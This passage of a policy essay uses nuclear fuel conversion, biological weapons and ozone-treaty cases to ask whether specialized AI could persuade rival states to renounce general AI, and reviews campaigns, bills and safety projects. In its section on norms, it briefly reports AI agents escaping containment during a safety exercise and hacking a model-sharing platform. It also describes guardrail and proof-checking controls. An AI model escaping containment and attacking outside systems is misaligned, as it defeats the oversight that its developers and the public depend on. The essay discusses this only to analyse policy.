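Research reactors produce neutrons, which scientists use to study materials and make medical isotopes. Getting many neutrons out of a small core requires densely packed uranium-235, so designers often chose highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235. Some reactors use fuel enriched to 93 percent, which is good enough for a bomb. Many research reactors are at universities, and Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time not more money* notes that their security is lighter than at weapons plants.

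In 1978 the US Department of Energy began developing low-enriched fuel, with less than 20 percent uranium-235, that could go into the same reactors. The main difficulty is fitting enough uranium into the fuel. A fuel plate with one gram of 93 percent enriched uranium per cubic centimetre has 0.93 grams of uranium-235 in that volume. At 19.75 percent enrichment, the same volume needs about 4.7 grams of uranium to hold as much uranium-235, and slightly more in practice because the added uranium-238 absorbs neutrons.

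The older fuels could not hold that much uranium. A compound of uranium and silicon, which American regulators accepted in 1988, could hold up to 4.8 grams per cubic centimetre, enough for many reactors. High-performance reactors already pack their highly enriched uranium more tightly, so they need a denser fuel. For these, developers turned to an alloy of uranium and molybdenum. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) describes how the first version, grains of the alloy scattered through a plate, failed tests in 2006. They then switched to solid sheets of the alloy, which raised new manufacturing problems because the developers had not involved manufacturers early enough. The target date for finishing the conversions slipped from 2018 to 2035, partly for this reason and partly because the programme had added more reactors.

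The alloy has since worked in at least one demanding case. In 2025 Kyoto University finished converting a three-core facility that had run on highly enriched fuel. South Korea turned the alloy into powder, and a French company pressed it into fuel and clad it in aluminium. The result keeps the facility's performance and makes it more flexible, according to NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025). (NNSA is the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs the programme.)

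The total of 111 includes shutdowns as well as conversions. Nunez (2020), in *The ongoing effort to convert the world's research reactors*, counted 71 conversions in nearly 40 countries and 31 permanent shutdowns. An earlier NNSA total of 109 also included five facilities that make medical isotopes, and the 111 probably does too. The National Academies found that very few of the shutdowns were due to the programme. Most of those reactors had become obsolete, become too expensive or run out of work. The programme can therefore take credit for somewhat more than 70 conversions in 47 years.

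NNSA also counts a reactor as converted once its operators have loaded the first low-enriched fuel assembly, although replacing the rest can take years. The University of Michigan's reactor was the programme's first demonstration, in 1981, but its used highly enriched fuel stayed on site until October 1987.

In return for converting, operators got help from American experts with feasibility studies and the safety analyses that regulators require, and help from NNSA with buying the new fuel. The United States and Russia also took back used fuel that they had supplied, which relieved operators of a waste problem. By 2014 these removal programmes had collected about 5,000 kilograms of material, mostly highly enriched uranium. A 1992 American law also pressed operators to convert, by restricting exports of highly enriched uranium to reactors whose operators agreed to switch once a suitable fuel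 existed.

These incentives worked best on operators who could convert using existing fuel. By 2018 all eleven of Africa's operating research reactors were running on low-enriched fuel. Elsewhere progress has been slower. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* reports that 72 reactors still use highly enriched uranium, often for scientific reasons. Russia, which has many of them, had converted only one research reactor by 2014, and its cooperation with the United States then cooled. North Korea has refused to discuss conversion. In 2004 Germany opened a new reactor near Munich that uses highly enriched fuel, despite American objections.

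The United States also has six high-performance reactors that still need conversion, according to an NNSA presentation, and officials have given 2026 to 2032 as the period for doing it. American diplomats have spent decades asking other countries to give up a fuel that American scientists still find hard to replace. That is awkward, but it also shows foreign operators that the United States wants a substitute good enough for its own best reactors.

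A physicist at a converted reactor still runs the same experiments with nearly the same neutrons. The nearest parallel in AI would be a general-purpose model that stayed within Aguirre's limits and served customers so well that they hardly noticed the difference. The analogy still fails because the founders of many AI laboratories want generality itself, whereas reactor operators did not value enrichment for its own sake.

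### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. His officials saw nuclear weapons as a substitute, because they already deterred any attack that biological weapons might deter and were far more predictable. Biological weapons were also cheap enough for much weaker countries to build, so the United States would be better off if nobody developed them.

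The same reasoning applied to the Soviet Union, which also had an enormous nuclear arsenal. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing such weapons and took effect in 1975. The Soviet government then secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme. An organization called Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and hid much of the work in civilian pharmaceutical institutes. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Yeltsin acknowledged the real cause in 1992.

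The treaty did not provide for inspections, so Soviet leaders could cheat with little risk and could easily imagine that the Americans were cheating too. American intelligence may have encouraged that suspicion. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff described an operation in which double agents fed Moscow false reports that the United States was continuing its programme in secret. Some Soviet officials may therefore have thought they were keeping up with the Americans.

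The United States lost very little by giving up germ weapons, because they had almost no civilian use. General AI would have enormous civilian uses, so a state that gave it up would lose much more and have a stronger reason to cheat. Cheating might be harder to hide, though, because training the largest AI models takes data centres that use as much electricity as a city, whereas a germ weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine factory. Hiding it would become easier if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation.

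### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were damaging the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Companies used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. The United States banned most spray-can uses in 1978. This was easy because other propellants and simple pumps worked about as well, but replacing CFCs in refrigeration was much harder.

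DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, looked for replacements in the late 1970s but largely stopped in the early 1980s, when further regulation began to seem unlikely. It resumed in 1986, after scientists found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and an international agreement looked probable. That year the company said it could have replacements ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

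Most of the replacements for CFCs in refrigeration were not yet on the market when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Companies developed them because they expected rules, and the substitutes then made stricter rules affordable. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely. The AI proposal usually assumes the opposite order, in which specialized systems succeed first and states then decide they can do without general AI. Companies might invest much more in controllable tools if they expected a limit on general AI.

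The ozone agreement also gave reluctant countries reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay the cost of switching. China and India joined after the fund was created. Some Europeans had suspected that the Americans favoured controls because DuPont secretly had replacements ready, much as the French and British had suspected Carter's motives. This time the suspicion did not prevent an agreement, probably because European companies could make the replacements too.

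CFCs had no military importance, and no country expected to dominate another by making more of them. Scientists could also measure the damage, whereas the catastrophe Tegmark fears from AGI has not happened and may come without measurable warning. The makers of CFCs could sell the replacements, often at a higher price. Google or Microsoft could sell specialized systems in place of general ones, but many of their customers currently want the general ones.

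### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Substitute, judged by the rival's own purposes | Help and leverage | Security stakes | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | same electricity, but no independence from uranium suppliers | promised fuel; control over American-supplied fuel | high, because of energy supply | Britain took about 40 years to stop; France continues |
| Research reactor fuel | nearly the same neutrons, once the fuel was dense enough | technical help, removal of used fuel, export limits | low for most operators | 47 years, unfinished |
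| Biological weapons | nuclear weapons deterred attack about as well | a treaty without inspections | high | the Soviet programme lasted about two more decades |
| CFCs | close replacements at a somewhat higher cost | trade limits, extra time, a fund | almost none | 13 years from warning to treaty |

Substitutes did best when they gave the other side what it wanted, which often differed from what the persuader thought it should want. Carter offered Japan cheaper electricity when Japan wanted security of supply, whereas the reactor programme offered physicists the neutrons they were already using. Presenting AlphaFold to a government worried about military dependence would repeat Carter's mistake, because AlphaFold doesn't address that worry.

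The Soviet case suggests that a good substitute may not be enough to make a rival give up a technology. By the Americans' reasoning, the Soviet Union already had an excellent substitute for germ weapons, but its leaders kept the germ weapons too. A state with good specialized AI could likewise decide that it also wanted general AI, particularly if it doubted that others had stopped pursuing it.

Offering help persuades a rival only if the rival can't get that help elsewhere. Cleary (2012) notes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* that American presidents have repeatedly offered guaranteed supplies of nuclear fuel to countries that would not make their own. The idea has not caught on, and he thinks this is mainly because the open market already supplies plenty of fuel. Removing countries' used reactor fuel was a better inducement because few others would take it. Offering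 specialized AI in exchange for restraint would have the same weakness as offering guaranteed fuel, since anyone can already download AlphaFold's predictions for free.

Cleary also examines American efforts to keep Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan from making nuclear fuel, which had mixed results. He concludes that governments are most likely to give way when they consider their relationship with the United States vital and believe that making fuel would endanger it. In 1976, South Korea, which American troops were protecting, dropped a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant under American pressure. The Shah's Iran rejected a proposal for a shared regional plant, which its officials resented as a way of imposing foreign control. Henry Kissinger publicly supported shared plants but privately called the idea a "fraud".

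This kind of leverage might work on allies who want their own general AI, such as South Korea today. It would not work on China, which does not depend on American protection. Even with allies, the United States has often put the alliance first, as Carter did at Tokai Mura. Each exception makes the next refusal harder to defend. The South Korean government has asked why it can't reprocess spent fuel when Japan can.

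None of the four cases shows a substitute persuading a major power to give up something it considered vital to its security. The easy conversions involved university laboratories and small reactors, and the ozone treaty involved refrigerators. The closest case to a counterexample is Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons without being promised anything in return, but he had already concluded that they added little to American security. The Soviet Union did not reach that conclusion even about biological weapons, and a country promoting specialized AI would need its rival to reach it about general AI.

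The slow pace is also a problem for repeating the reactor programme with AI. Engineers had time to fail with one substitute fuel and try another because the fuel they had to match, highly enriched uranium, worked no better in 2025 than in 1978. Designers of specialized AI have to match general models that improve every few months.

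## How a norm against general AI could spread, and how far it has

Governments everywhere, not just one rival, would have to come to see building general AI as something responsible states do not do. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard account of how such norms spread, with women's suffrage and the laws of war as its main examples.

### The life of a norm

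Finnemore and Sikkink divide a norm's life into three stages. In the first, norm entrepreneurs such as Tegmark try to persuade governments to adopt the norm. They need an organization to work from and usually a movement inside each country, because few governments adopt a new norm this early without pressure at home. In the second stage, which they call a cascade, states start to copy one another. Governments that have accepted the norm praise those that follow and criticize those that refuse, and leaders give way partly because they want other countries and their own citizens to think well of them. By the third stage people have stopped discussing the norm, just as hardly anyone now asks whether women should vote.

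Many norms never leave the first stage. A cascade rarely begins before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm. Campaigners took from 1848 to 1930 to win women the vote in twenty countries, roughly a third of those that existed at the time. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread much faster. Sixty states supported it by May 1997, and 124 had accepted the treaty by the end of that year.

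It also matters which states join. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state. France and Britain both made land mines, and their decision in mid-1997 to support the ban may have helped start the cascade. The norm spread even though the United States refused to join.

A norm against general AI could not spread as the norm against land mines did, through many states joining while major powers stayed out. A land-mine treaty without the United States still saves lives in other countries, but a ban on general AI without the United States or China would leave the danger roughly where it was. Most states couldn't build general AI, so a third of the United Nations' 193 members could renounce it without changing what the United States or China does.

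Finnemore and Sikkink also collect ideas about which norms succeed. Clear and specific norms do better than vague ones. So do norms that protect innocent people from bodily harm, especially when the path from the act to the harm is short. This may explain why campaigners succeeded against slavery and failed against alcohol, although many of the same people ran both campaigns. Norms also do better when admired states promote them, when a war or an economic collapse has just discredited older ideas, or when they resemble norms that people already hold. For example, opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress until they called it mutilation and presented it as violence against women.

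Insecurity about status can help or hinder the spread of a norm against general AI. A government unsure of its standing may adopt new norms eagerly to win respect, but Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that developing countries buy advanced weapons for much the same reason. A government could want a national AI model for that reason too.

### Still in the first stage

The campaign against general AI meets few of these conditions. Extinction is bodily harm, but the chain of events leading to it is long and nobody has observed the outcome. The countries most admired for their AI are trying to build more of it. The closest thing to a shock came in July 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts. The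 incident alarmed people, but it discredited careless testing more than the goal of general AI.

A norm can exist even where states break it, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest looking at how those states explain themselves. In the 1990s American officials kept justifying the use of land mines in South Korea, which they would not have done if they had thought nobody objected. Heads of state offer no such excuses for pursuing powerful AI. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to stay ahead of China, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

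Company heads sound a little more apologetic. In January 2026 Hassabis, then still running Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Both remarks appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. People talk like this when they feel they owe an explanation, so a weak form of the norm may already exist among the people building general AI, though it has not yet stopped any of them.

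### The October 2025 statement

The campaign's largest public success is a one-sentence statement that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025 (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*, 2025). It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports building it.

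More than 50,000 people signed, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern AI; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Trump. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. A coalition like this could become the domestic movement that a norm needs in its first stage, at least in the United States. The institute's previous letter, in March 2023, asked for a six-month halt to training the largest models and had no effect on the companies.

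Several signatories went beyond the statement and said that superintelligence was unnecessary. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote that controllable tools could deliver AI's benefits far more reliably. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wanted powerful tools for curing diseases as fast as possible and called superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary". But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the statement as simply a demand for adequate safety measures, and Bengio wrote about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Someone who badly wants superintelligence but is content to wait for it could sign in good faith, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many people think specialized tools are enough.

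American voters are one of the few groups that could make Washington a critical state in the campaign's favour, but the polling has the same limitation, because it doesn't show that they would give up general AI for good. In a national poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent supported robust regulation, and only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but a person who wants some rules for AI companies might still want America to win. The 64 percent is the better figure, but it measures caution. A separate poll that the Future of Life Institute publicized the same month found that nearly 70 percent of voters, Republicans included, considered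 oversight of AI companies very or extremely important.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. They published the proposal on 23 September. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to twenty years.

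*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people's cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is close to what this debate usually calls AGI. The Future of Life Institute uses a stricter definition, AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Trump's habit of using the word for all AI blurs its meaning further. These inconsistent definitions are a problem for a campaign that would benefit from a clear and specific norm.

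The bill's effect on specialized systems is less clear than that definition suggests. AlphaFold falls outside the definition because it is superhuman in only one domain, and Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. But the bill would also prohibit developing, owning, funding or deploying any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and the six listed characteristics concern what a system can do, however narrow it is. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which a specialized chip-design program might have. Another is the capacity to help somebody design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which a protein-design program might have. The bill describes a precursor as something that "could lead to" superintelligence, and a court might decide that a protein-design program does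 not meet that description. Sanders and Casar probably did not mean to ban such tools, but a biotechnology company would want the bill to exempt them explicitly.

Del Schlangen objects in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would outlaw general-purpose models that companies already run. When its sponsors announced it, they said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, which is the first trait on their list. If Schlangen is right, the bill is much stricter than Aguirre's plan, which keeps very capable general-purpose models legal. Someone telling a rival that it would lose little by stopping could not then cite the bill as an example, because it would take away many of the tools that make the claim believable.

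Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, though he notes that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

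By November Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and thought some Republicans might support it. Such a ban would leave alone most specialized tools and most current uses of general-purpose models. It is also a more specific norm, but it would be hard to write into law. Schlangen points out that the original bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because Anthropic uses AI in its own research. Legislators would have to decide how much of that help to allow.

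### What governments have taken up

Governments are more willing to say that people must stay in charge. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. His office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place to try because both critical states belong to it. According to *Business Quarter* in December, Burnham wants to settle international principles before Britain passes its own AI law.

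Trump and Xi also discussed AI in November, when they met in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that, according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Such an agreement would extend an understanding from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

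Campaigners and governments have been spreading at least three messages, and only one of them has reached the people who run the critical states.

| Message | What it asks of a state able to build general AI | Who has taken it up |
|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in control | oversight, testing and a person behind important decisions | Britain's prime minister; Trump and Xi, in general terms |
| Do not build superintelligence | stop at some level of capability, permanently or until it is safe | more than 50,000 signatories; a bill in Congress |
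| General AI is unnecessary | choose other tools out of self-interest | some signatories and campaigners |

A state can accept human control and still build general AI as fast as it likes. Trump talked about winning superintelligence in September and about guardrails in November, and saw no conflict between the two. Accepting the first message might even weaken the third, because a government that trusts its guardrails expects smaller losses from accidents (R in the rule for continuing or stopping) and so has less reason to stop.

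Tegmark's best approach may be to take literally the agreed message that humans should stay in control. AGI in Aguirre's sense works without oversight, so a government that has promised to keep humans in control could hardly deploy it without breaking that promise. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, this argument ties a new norm to an accepted one. But officials can define control loosely. In one 24-hour period of the war on Iran, Maven helped strike a target about every minute and a half. Several officers may have been approving strikes at once, but some of those approvals were probably brief.

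The claim that general AI is unnecessary describes a state's interests, not its duties, so it isn't strictly a norm, but it could help a norm spread. The founders of the Red Cross had to persuade commanders that sparing medical staff and the wounded was compatible with winning wars, and suffragists had to persuade many women that voting was in their interest. Someone who wants governments to renounce general AI will similarly need to persuade them that they can do so without giving up too much, and the success of specialized systems could be part of that argument.

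### Whether rivals would believe the messenger

In China, the argument would first have to overcome a suspicion that Song-Chun Zhu described in a January 2025 speech at Peking University, where he leads the Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Zhu, who also sits on the national committee of China's main political advisory body, said that general AI depends on data, computing power and chips, but that a struggle for global confidence and "control of the narrative" lies behind the technical contest. Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, reported the speech and an interview for an outlet of China's state-run news service.

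According to Zhu, a story told mainly by Americans has convinced the world that other countries can't overcome the barriers of data, computing power and chips. Zhu argues that investors therefore put their money into the United States, while companies elsewhere lose confidence and invest cautiously, so the gap widens and the story looks true. Nine days after the speech, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that many people took as evidence that the barriers were lower than Americans had said.

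Zhu did not discuss calls for restraint, but his argument easily extends to them. If Americans first told China that it could not build general AI, an American who now says that China doesn't need to build it will seem to be discouraging it again, more politely. Zhu also contrasts general AI with specialized systems. By his definition, a general system can complete unlimited tasks instead of a predefined set, and can identify for itself what needs doing. He wants China to build one in its own way, with less data and harder tasks. He has a research programme to promote, and he was speaking for himself, but officials who share his view would see a demonstration of narrow tools as advice to stay behind.

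American export controls on chips give them a reason to share it. In July 2026 Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society talked to companies and people close to regulators at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He reports in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main grievance. The people he met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Several said that if Washington really cared about safety it would let China have more computing power, because a laboratory short of chips tests less thoroughly. Companies that want chips would say that anyway, but it shows how they interpret American talk of safety.

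Sanders and Casar's bill would make this worse. It would commit the United States to preventing superintelligence anywhere in the world, through international agreements and "policies such as export controls". A Chinese official could reasonably see that as the existing chip policy with a new justification.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay whose writer has also published with Graylin, argues that the controls have blocked progress towards shared safety rules, which could not work without China. Its example of a changed message is Amodei, who warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Eight years later he was among the strongest supporters of the controls and of winning the race. Amodei could answer that he still fears catastrophe and now thinks a democratic lead is the safest response.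 To someone in Beijing, though, that answer is a reason for only the American side to build general AI.

The companies' promises do not help much either. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each saying they would stop or pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful about it. Sanders opposes these companies, but a foreign government has even less reason than he does to take their word, and it can see that they are still building.

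A messenger who gives something up is easier to believe. The United States gave up little when Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and when Carter retreated from plutonium in 1977, which is partly why neither decision did much to convince anyone. If Congress passed even the skinny bill, American companies would be giving up something they plainly want, and that would be a much stronger signal than any specialized system. The risk is that Chinese companies might treat it as a chance to catch up.

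People outside the United States could also promote a norm against general AI. At first, norms depend on people inside each country, and China has AI safety scientists such as Zeng Yi. Britain is a plausible go-between because it invited China to its first AI safety summit in 2023, though Beijing also knows that Britain is a close American ally. China also has its own platform, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026, with no major Western democracy among them. It works to spread training and AI infrastructure to poorer countries, so any norm it produces will probably be that everyone should have AI.

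Graylin also thought in July that proposals based on the risk of losing control of AI were unlikely to get far with Chinese regulators, who mostly understood safety as control of information. But the warnings about that risk from Xi and in Qiushi are probably more persuasive in Beijing than anything Tegmark could say, because they come from inside China.

### Two attempts to build the alternative

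Some researchers are trying to build a safer kind of AI that others might choose. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors that included the Future of Life Institute. Its main idea is Scientist AI, which he and his colleagues had described that February in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part of the system would generate theories to explain what it observes, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. Both would include estimates of their uncertainty, and neither would have goals of its own or act in the world.

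Bengio and his colleagues hope that researchers, companies and policymakers will prefer this path once they see that it offers the benefits of AI without the dangers of autonomous agents. The theory behind persuading rivals with AlphaFold is similar, but a machine that can assess any scientific claim is very general, much like the "oracle" in Aguirre's scheme. If it worked, it would show that AI can be broad without being autonomous, and a rival that wants breadth would find this more relevant than a protein predictor.

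Bengio and his colleagues also propose using Scientist AI alongside the agents they warn against, as a guardrail. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit. This might prevent accidents, but it would also make agents safer to use, so governments holding back out of fear would have less reason to do so.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of risky research, put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI under the mathematician David Dalrymple. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he wrote with Bengio, Tegmark and others, had set out the approach. For an electricity grid, for example, engineers and AI systems together write a mathematical model of how the grid behaves, and people specify what must never happen, such as a blackout above a certain size. A powerful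 AI then designs a controller and supplies a proof that, according to the model, the chance of breaking the specification stays below an agreed limit. A small, trusted program checks the proof. This would provide the sort of quantitative guarantee Tegmark wants regulators to demand, though it would only be as good as the model of the grid.

Dalrymple's theory of influence is economic. If guaranteed systems run grids or supply chains better than people do now, companies and governments should want them for their own sake, and developers would have a reason to offer guarantees. The process produces a specialized controller, which fits the argument that narrow tools are enough. But the programme relies on advanced general-purpose AI to build the model and find the proof, so a government impressed by the controller would also have a reason to want better general-purpose AI.

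Neither project has yet given anyone a reason to change policy. LawZero's public work appears to be mainly research papers and designs, and Safeguarded AI has mostly paid for mathematics, software and early trials by outside teams. Neither has had a public success close to AlphaFold's. General-purpose models, meanwhile, have become very good at writing formal proofs, as the Riemann hypothesis showed, without either project's help.

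The proof-checking idea could be useful with rivals for a different reason. A government can run the checker itself, without having to trust whoever wrote the proof. Several of the people Graylin met in Shanghai suggested, without prompting, an international standard for testing AI safety, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Tools that give the same answer in Beijing and Washington would suit such a scheme. But they would mostly help governments agree on how to control general AI, which governments already say they want to do.
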